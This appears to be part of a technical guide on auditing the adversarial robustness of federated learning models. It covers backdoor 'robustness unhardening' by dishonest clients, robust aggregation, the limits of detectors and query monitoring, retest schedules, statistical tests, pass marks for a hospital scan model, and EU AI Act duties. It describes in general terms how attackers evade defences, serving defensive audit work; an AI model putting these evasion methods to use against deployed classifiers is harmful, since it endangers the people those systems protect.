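Further training is particularly risky because some clients may want to weaken the model. Kim, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied clients who send manipulated updates that remove the effect of adversarial training but preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs. This attack, which they call robustness unhardening, leaves the model more vulnerable to evasion attacks after release.

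In the first test, one client out of 40 attacked a federation that used adversarial training and plain federated averaging:

| Data | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 85.0% | 42.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.5% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 0.4% |
| CelebA | 80.9% | 82.2% | 51.6% | 0.1% |
| Fake news | 72.8% | 78.6% | 38.0% | 5.6% |

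Clean accuracy rose on three of the four datasets, so a federation that tracked only clean accuracy would have seen an improvement just as it lost its protection.

The attacker in this test already had an unprotected model to work from, which a real client normally wouldn't. But Kim, Li and their co-authors also showed that a few clients could produce such a model themselves.

Robust aggregation means combining the updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. Against a single attempt by one client, it worked well. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed at 42.3% with a trimmed mean of each weight and at 41.6% with the median. Against several clients over 20 rounds, the trimmed mean mostly failed. A hybrid did somewhat better by using the median for 5 of the network's 21 layers:

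| Dishonest clients out of 40 | Share trimmed at each end | Robust accuracy, trimmed mean | Robust accuracy, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 12.1% | 23.7% |

If all 40 clients reported, the server trimmed two, four, four and eight values from each end in these tests, always fewer than the number of dishonest clients. The table therefore doesn't show how a trimmed mean would perform if it removed more values than the attackers could supply. However, stronger trimming also discards values from honest clients with unusual data.

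The median lost only a little robustness until more than half of the clients were dishonest. However, the server has to see individual updates to calculate the median, and ordinary secure aggregation hides them. When only 15 of the 40 clients had enough computing power to make adversarial examples, robustness was 14% lower with the trimmed mean and 20% lower with the median than when all clients made an equal share.

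Five of 40 clients is the same share as one hospital in a federation of eight. The simplest protection is to stop training once the audit begins. A federation that must continue training can run PGD on a few hundred public inputs after every round. A fall in accuracy under attack from 43% to nearly zero would be visible even with 50 images.

### Automatic detection of altered inputs

Detectors, which a product could use to recognise and reject adversarial inputs, have a poor record against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), no detector that looked for unusual internal features withstood an informed attack.

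Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a reason to expect this. Take a detector that either labels an input or rejects it. It is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ and never rejects anything:

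1. The classifier receives an altered image $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away from $x$. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it. The label is right, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts.
3. At least one exists, because $x$ itself lies within that distance.
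4. Any image that the search finds is at most $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ away from $x$. The detector accepted it, so its label must be right.

The search in step 2 is far too slow for a real neural network, so the proof doesn't provide a practical classifier or rule out a good detector. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because the construction needs no extra data, and lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does.

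Auditors can use the theorem to check whether a claim is plausible. Suppose a vendor reports that its detector achieves 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of size 8/255, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense. If that is true, there must be a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, though it may be very slow. When Tramèr wrote, the best figure without extra training data was about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. Auditors need current classifier figures to make this comparison. If a claim seems implausible, the detector needs to be tested with a stronger attack before anyone relies on it.

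The auditor has to attack the detector itself, as *Learning to Verify* (2026) recommends, and also count false alarms on fresh, unaltered inputs. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, one detector seemed to catch every informed attack but also rejected 77% of ordinary inputs. The high false-alarm rate had gone unnoticed because the rejection threshold was set using the same data as the detector.

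Even a good detector can overwhelm the people who check its alerts. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a service that handles 10,000 inputs a day would get about 500 false alarms a day. If ten of those inputs were attacks and the detector caught them all, about 2% of the alerts would be genuine.

### Why query monitoring misses clients

Some defences try to detect the making of an adversarial example rather than the finished input. An attacker who relies on the product's answers typically sends many similar images, each slightly different from the last. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, stored each account's recent queries and measured the average distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours among them. If that distance was too small, the system flagged the account. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary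 training images sent in random order.

Monitoring queries can slow down outsiders, but Chen, Carlini and Wagner say it can't detect attacks that need no queries. A client with its own copy of the model can make thousands of attempts locally and send the product only the one that worked. The query history then contains a single image from the attack, with no similar queries to raise suspicion. A former client with an old copy, or anyone with a good surrogate model, can do the same. If the product runs on the attacker's phone, there may be no central query history.

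Newer monitoring has the same limit. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that attackers can evade its method only by adding so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. That may be true of attackers who must query the product and want to stay unnoticed, but not of those who prepare the input elsewhere. A spammer also may not care how strange an image looks.

Monitoring also involves the same loss of privacy as query limits, and the server has to store the inputs as well. A federation can still use monitoring against outsiders, but auditors shouldn't assume that it limits what clients can do.

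### When to test again

Neither detection nor monitoring can tell the owner reliably that attacks have begun, so the owner needs a schedule. A date alone isn't enough, since the model may change the day after a test. The audit plan should name the events that trigger a new one:

| Trigger | Tests to run |
|---|---|
| New weights from further training | Clean accuracy and white-box attacks on the fixed test set, before the new version goes out |
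| A new compressed file, filter or preprocessing step | The same attacks on the exact file, plus attacks designed around the new part |
| A new type of client, device or data | Local tests at the clients concerned, after checking that the limits on input changes still make sense |
| A new attack that works on similar models | That attack on the current version and on the version kept for rollback |
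| A suspected attack or an unexplained run of errors | A reconstruction of the attack, and robust accuracy at each recent training round |
| Three months without any other trigger | The fixed set with up-to-date attacks, and a new secret set |

Three months is only an example. A fraud filter under daily attack needs a shorter interval, while a photo album could wait longer.

Dai and colleagues offer a useful way to set deadlines for repair, with one limit on the loss for normal times and a looser one for a fixed grace period after the defender learns of a new attack. An owner might require 40% accuracy under all known attacks combined, accept 20% for 30 days after learning of a new attack, and withdraw the model if it hasn't recovered by then. Attackers may have known about the attack long before the grace period starts.

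### Fixed and secret test sets

A fixed regression set uses the same inputs, attacks and settings for every version, so a change in the score reflects a change in the model. Each client keeps its own part of the set and must never train on it. For each version, clients should make new adversarial examples using that version's weights and also replay examples saved from earlier versions, as a former client could. Passing only the replay is weak evidence of robustness, because any change to the weights can stop the old examples from working.

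Developers can fit a model to a fixed test once they are familiar with it, so the auditor also needs a secret test made of new inputs and held-out attacks. If scores on the fixed test rise over several versions while scores on the secret test stay flat, the developers have probably fitted the model to the fixed test.

In a federation, the auditor should first run a secret attack on public or reserved inputs. The attack is no longer secret once its code goes out to clients. The auditor can then add it to the regression set and prepare a new secret attack for the next audit.

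### Rolling back

The owner should keep the last version that passed, along with its test results and a fingerprint of the file, to undo a bad update quickly. The owner should also practise switching back, because an old model may not work with a newer app.

Rollback helps when the new weights caused the failure. If the cause is a new attack, the old version may fail too, and the owner will need to use one of the safeguards outside the model or limit how the model is used until a repair is ready. Rolling back after robustness unhardening doesn't remove the clients responsible, so training should stay paused until the federation has found them or changed how it combines updates.

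### Telling a real fall from chance

Suppose the audited model had 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 inputs, and an updated version has 46% on a different 1,000. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50\times0.50}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.46\times0.54}{1{,}000}}\approx0.022 .$$

The fall of 0.04 is about 1.8 standard errors. If the two versions were equally robust, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. That is suspicious but not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

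Testing both versions on the same 1,000 inputs detects more, because the inputs that both get right or both get wrong no longer add any noise. Let $b$ be the number that only the old version gets right under attack, and $c$ the number that only the new version gets right. The fall, measured in standard errors, is approximately

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} .$$

Suppose the new version fails under attack on 90 inputs that the old version got right, and gets right 50 that the old version failed on. Its robust accuracy again falls from 50% to 46%, but now $z=40/\sqrt{140}\approx3.4$, and chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests. For an 80% chance of detecting a four-point fall at the 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 2,450 inputs per version with separate samples, but only about 700 if both versions are tested on the same inputs and disagree this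 often.

The method suits federations because each client can compute $b$ and $c$ on its own inputs and return only the two counts. The server adds them up, with secure aggregation if necessary. The auditor should still check individual clients where the counts are large enough, because gains elsewhere can offset a loss at one hospital in the totals.

Attacks with random starting points give somewhat different results from run to run. Running the attack twice on the unchanged model measures this variation, and using the same random seeds and several restarts reduces it.

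Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a model never changed and its owner ran 12 independent monthly tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one apparent change would be 46%. After a first warning, the owner can hold back an update and confirm the result on new inputs before rolling anything back. Tests can also miss small losses that add up. Ten updates that each lower the score by one point could all pass a comparison with the previous version, so the owner also needs to compare each new version with the one that passed the full audit.

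## Deciding whether to release the model

No single attack success rate is acceptable for every model. A rate of 20% may not matter for an app that sorts holiday photos, but it could cause serious losses for a bank that uses a model to approve payments. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives no figure but requires organisations to set a threshold before the test, based on the task and the context of use, and to justify it in writing.

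### Working out a pass mark

One way to set a threshold is to start from the most harm that the owner could accept. Suppose attackers make $N$ attempts a year and fool the model in a share $s$ of them. A share $q$ of those successes also gets past the other safeguards, and each one that does causes harm $H$. The expected harm is $NsqH$. If the owner can accept at most $T$, the attack success rate has to satisfy

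$$s\le\frac{T}{NqH}.$$

In an invented example, a bank expects 10,000 attempted frauds a year and can accept €100,000 in losses from them. Its device check misses a quarter of the frauds that fool the model, and each fraud that gets past both costs €500. The model passes if at most $100{,}000/(10{,}000\times0.25\times500)$, or 8%, of the attempts fool it.

The number of attempts to expect depends partly on what the attacker stands to gain. If a successful fraud brings in $G$ and each attempt costs $C$, an attempt is profitable only when $sqG>C$. With $G=€400$, $C=€30$ and $q=0.25$, fraud becomes unprofitable once $s$ falls below $30/(0.25\times400)$, or 30%. The bank should still use a pass mark of 8%, since some criminals won't know the odds and will try anyway. If the gain rises and the number of attempts doubles, the pass mark falls to 4%.

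This calculation assumes that attackers don't know in advance which inputs will work, but a client with the weights can test inputs on its own copy of the model and send only the ones that succeed. If a fraudster can choose among 20 payments, and the attack has an independent 8% chance of working on each, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.92^{20}$, or about 81%. To bring that down to 8%, the attack would have to work on only about 0.4% of payments.

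Few models are likely to meet such a strict limit. Even the top CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's count had an attack success rate of about 20%. Fraud detection is a different task, but an owner who needs a rate below 1% should probably plan on better safeguards or a narrower use rather than more training.

A strict pass mark also requires a lot of test data. The auditor should compare the mark with the upper end of the Wilson interval, because the measured rate could be low by luck. If no attack succeeds on 100 inputs, the upper end is still 3.7%. Lowering it to 0.4% would take about 960 inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, with no successful attacks on any of them.

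$N$ and $H$ are usually guesses, so the owner should repeat the calculation with the worst plausible values. The plan also needs a minimum clean accuracy and a threshold for the worst-performing client.

### A hospital imaging model

The figures in this example are illustrative. Eight hospitals have trained a shared model to find bleeding in head scans. Scans that the model flags move to the front of the radiologist's list, but a radiologist still reads every scan. Before the hospitals had the model, a scan waited about an hour. Now flagged scans wait ten minutes and the others wait up to four hours.

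The main threat is an employee of one hospital who has the final weights, can alter scans before they reach the model, and wants scans with bleeding to go unflagged. The audit also covers a former member with an old copy of the model and an outsider with a surrogate model. It counts a scan as broken if any attack by any of the three works. Radiologists have set limits on the alterations and confirmed that the bleeding is still visible in the altered scans.

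The hospitals see 10,000 patients with bleeding a year, or about 100 a month at each hospital. They assume that the attacker alters every such scan at one hospital for a month before anyone notices, and that 2% of the patients whose scans go unflagged suffer lasting harm from the wait. They decide they can accept an expected 0.5 lasting injuries from such an incident. The pass mark is therefore $0.5/(100\times0.02)$, so at most 25% of the altered scans may go unflagged.

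The 2% already accounts for a radiologist reading the scan within four hours, so there is no separate $q$. Someone who wants to hurt patients may not care about money, so the hospitals assume that the attack will happen and don't lower the estimate based on the attacker's gain. Choosing 0.5 is a moral judgement, which the hospitals' leadership should make with patients' representatives rather than leave to the auditor.

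The hospitals also require the model to flag at least 80% of scans with bleeding when nobody attacks. These are the results:

| Hospitals | Scans with bleeding | Flagged before attack | Hidden by an attack | Attack success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seven | 1,900 | 1,790 | 331 | 18.5% (16.8–20.4%) |
| Eighth | 100 | 90 | 45 | 50.0% (39.9–60.1%) |
| All eight | 2,000 | 1,880 | 376 | 20.0% (18.3–21.9%) |

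The model passes the audit for the federation as a whole and for each of the first seven hospitals, but it clearly fails at the eighth, which has an older scanner. If the hospitals had looked only at the pooled figure, they would have released the model everywhere.

**The decision.** The hospitals release the model with four conditions:

- The eighth hospital reads its scans in order of arrival until it has adapted the model to its scanner and passed a new audit on fresh scans.
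- Any hospital whose unflagged scans wait longer than four hours stops using the model and reads scans in order of arrival.
- If the number of flagged scans suddenly doubles, the hospital also goes back to order of arrival. An attacker could fill the front of the list with healthy scans to delay the urgent ones.
- The approval covers one exact file, and new weights need new tests.

The four-hour condition matters as much as the model's robustness. If short staffing stretched the wait to 12 hours and tripled the risk of lasting harm to 6%, the pass mark for attack success rate would drop to 8.3%, and all eight hospitals would fail. To release the model without that condition, every hospital would need an attack success rate below 8.3%.

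They would have to refuse a release that let the model clear scans without a radiologist, because a patient with hidden bleeding might then get no treatment. If 40% of such patients suffered lasting harm, the limit would be 1.25%, far below the measured 20%.

Refusing to release the model also does harm, because patients with bleeding would go back to waiting an hour. The hospitals should consider this when they decide how much harm is acceptable. If they bring it up only after a model has failed, they can use it to justify almost any result.

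### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, the owner may also have a legal duty to protect the model. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, credit assessment and medical devices.

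Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, names adversarial examples. It requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks, but only "where appropriate". The wording leaves several questions open for an auditor:

- **How much robustness is enough?** The Article sets no perturbation budget, list of attacks or minimum robust accuracy. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the Article has no matching rule for robust accuracy. It leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage.
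- **Which attackers count?** Systems must resist "unauthorised third parties". A client has permission to train the model but presumably not to fool it, so the duty probably covers internal attackers. The Article doesn't spell this out.
- **Does the model itself have to be robust?** The duty applies to the whole AI system, while most attacks test only the model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses this difference. In the hospital example, the owner could argue that prompt reading by radiologists makes the system appropriate even though the model is fairly easy to fool.

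*Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the thoroughness of robustness testing among the points that need judgement in context. It cites fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches, so the model's owner has good reason to record the basis for that judgement.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment and credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

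A system already on the market by its compliance date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether new weights from further federated training would count as a design change. An owner who plans to keep training should get legal advice before relying on the exemption.

The Omnibus also creates or confirms two ways to avoid duplicate work. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where some of the Act's requirements can be limited because product laws already give equivalent protection. A system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

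The Act's treatment of medical devices could still change. Its requirements apply to them directly, as Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, notes. But Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would remove them from the high-risk requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects lawmakers to settle the overlap with the Act mainly in the revision of the medical device rules. A hospital federation should check the outcome before planning around the 2028 date.

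### Standards and guidance

Technical standards can fill in some of what Article 15 leaves open, but they are binding only if a law or contract makes them so. The most relevant one, *prEN 18282* from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft. It is meant to support Article 15(5) and provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is good enough. It has clauses on choosing attacks, what the attacker knows and acceptance criteria.

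If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it will be presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Following the draft does not give this presumption. The public consultation in Germany ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards institute, and publication is scheduled for 12 January 2027.

The draft also lets a provider use other measures when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. A phone company could use this provision to explain why it ran a shorter attack on old devices. But auditors should check that the company provides evidence about the substitute and isn't just making an excuse to skip the test.

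The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks more generally. Its first part, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021), is a technical report that gives an overview and sets no requirements. It describes six steps: stating the goals, planning the tests, running them, analysing the results, interpreting them and deciding whether the model met the goals.

If the model doesn't meet the threshold for release, the team goes back to an earlier step and may add or change metrics. Changing metrics makes sense when the test was faulty, but developers could also do it to replace a threshold the model failed to meet. The audit report should therefore keep the original threshold and result, and explain every later change.

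ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which yield a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. An owner who requires a proof of robustness before release needs to decide beforehand how to treat inconclusive results. Counting them as passes would allow the model to be released without that proof.

The third part is the draft that requires thresholds to be set in advance. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO still listed it as under development in June. Its short clause on adversarial robustness proposes measuring the share of inputs that a model misclassifies under a fixed maximum change, using attacks such as FGSM and PGD. It doesn't require attacks designed around the model's defence, so a model with masked gradients could pass. An auditor can use the draft's rules on thresholds and documentation but needs stronger attacks.

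In the United States, Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition of their taxonomy, NIST AI 100-2, in March 2025. It is guidance and creates no legal duty. The taxonomy helps teams describe attackers in terms that other teams will understand, but it doesn't set a passing score. NIST uploaded a corrected version that April and noted another error in June, so a report that cites the taxonomy should specify the version.

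### Who is responsible

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which is the body that develops a system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system. A federation doesn't fit neatly into these roles. If a company runs the server and sells the model to hospitals, the company is probably the provider. If eight hospitals build a model together and each puts it into service under its own name, each hospital may be a provider.

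The Omnibus requires a provider and any third party that supplies a model, component or process for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. That list of supplied items doesn't mention updates from federated clients, but it would still be wise to treat clients as suppliers, because the provider can't test the model on their data without their help.

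A hospital that personalises the model could also become the provider of its own version if it changes the system enough. The original provider would then normally have to give the hospital the technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures, including audit results.

AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory agency, says in its non-binding guide to Article 15 that deployers also have to take cybersecurity measures of their own. A federation should therefore assign the work before training starts. One sensible division is:

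| Body | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Server operator | The history of the model, the rule for combining updates, and a working rollback |
| Each client | Its local tests, the accuracy of its counts, and keeping test inputs out of training |
| Provider | The pass marks, the repairs and the final release decision |
| Deployer | The safeguards, staying within the approved use, and reporting suspected attacks |

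One organisation may fill several of these roles. The agreement should name one person who can stop the model without waiting for a vote, and specify who pays if a client has to go without it. Otherwise the eighth hospital in the example would have a reason to hide its bad result.

### Whether the auditor should be independent

Developers often overestimate the robustness of their own models, as the retests by Croce and Hein and by Tramèr and colleagues showed. The developers may have been honest, but people who have spent months building a defence may not be the best at breaking it.

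For a model that could seriously harm people, someone who doesn't report to the developers should run the final attacks. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the result. The developers should still explain the model and its defences, since an outsider without their help may miss the best attack. For a low-risk product, a separate team within the company may be enough.

Independent audits are harder to arrange within a federation. A member hospital has an interest in the outcome, and a member bank may compete with the other members. An auditor from either would also learn how to attack everyone else's model. An outside auditor avoids these conflicts of interest, but the federation still needs strict rules on who can keep the attack code.

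Under the EU's Omnibus, a product doesn't need an outside assessor just because it contains high-risk AI, and the manufacturer can sometimes rely on harmonised standards instead. Even when a certification body is involved, the owner should ask whether it will run attacks on the model or only review the owner's documents.

### What the audit report must contain

Another team should be able to repeat the audit without asking the first team what it did. The report needs:

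- the fingerprint of the exact model file, its number format, and all preprocessing, filters and personalised versions;
- the intended use, the safeguards, and the attackers that the audit covered or left out, with reasons;
- the limits on input changes, and the results of the human checks;
- the pass marks, the assumptions behind them, and proof that they predate the results;
- the attack code and software versions, with every loss, step size, number of steps, restart and random seed;
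- the source of the test inputs at each client, how the client selected them, and a fingerprint of the list;
- the counts for each attack and for all attacks combined, broken down by client where privacy allows, with intervals;
- every discarded input, failed device and departure from the plan;
- earlier failed results and the repairs that followed;
- the decision, its conditions and expiry, any objections, and the name of the person who made it.

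A second team usually can't get the clients' data, so it can't repeat the whole audit on its own. The report should include results on a small public dataset that anyone can reproduce. To check the results on private data, the second team can send the same code back to the clients and compare the new counts with the old ones. Small differences may come from hardware or random choices, so the report should include how much the counts varied between the first team's two runs of the attacks.

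Publishing the full audit would help attackers, especially if it includes code for an attack that still works. The owner can publish the threat model, limits, pass marks, results and conditions, but keep working attacks and identifiable client results in a confidential annex for regulators and later auditors.

The methods in research papers on federated attacks can help a model's owner plan an audit, but the papers can't replace an audit report because their scores aren't evidence about the owner's model. Kim and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Fime and colleagues all used simulated clients, and none of them had to decide whether a particular product was safe enough to release.
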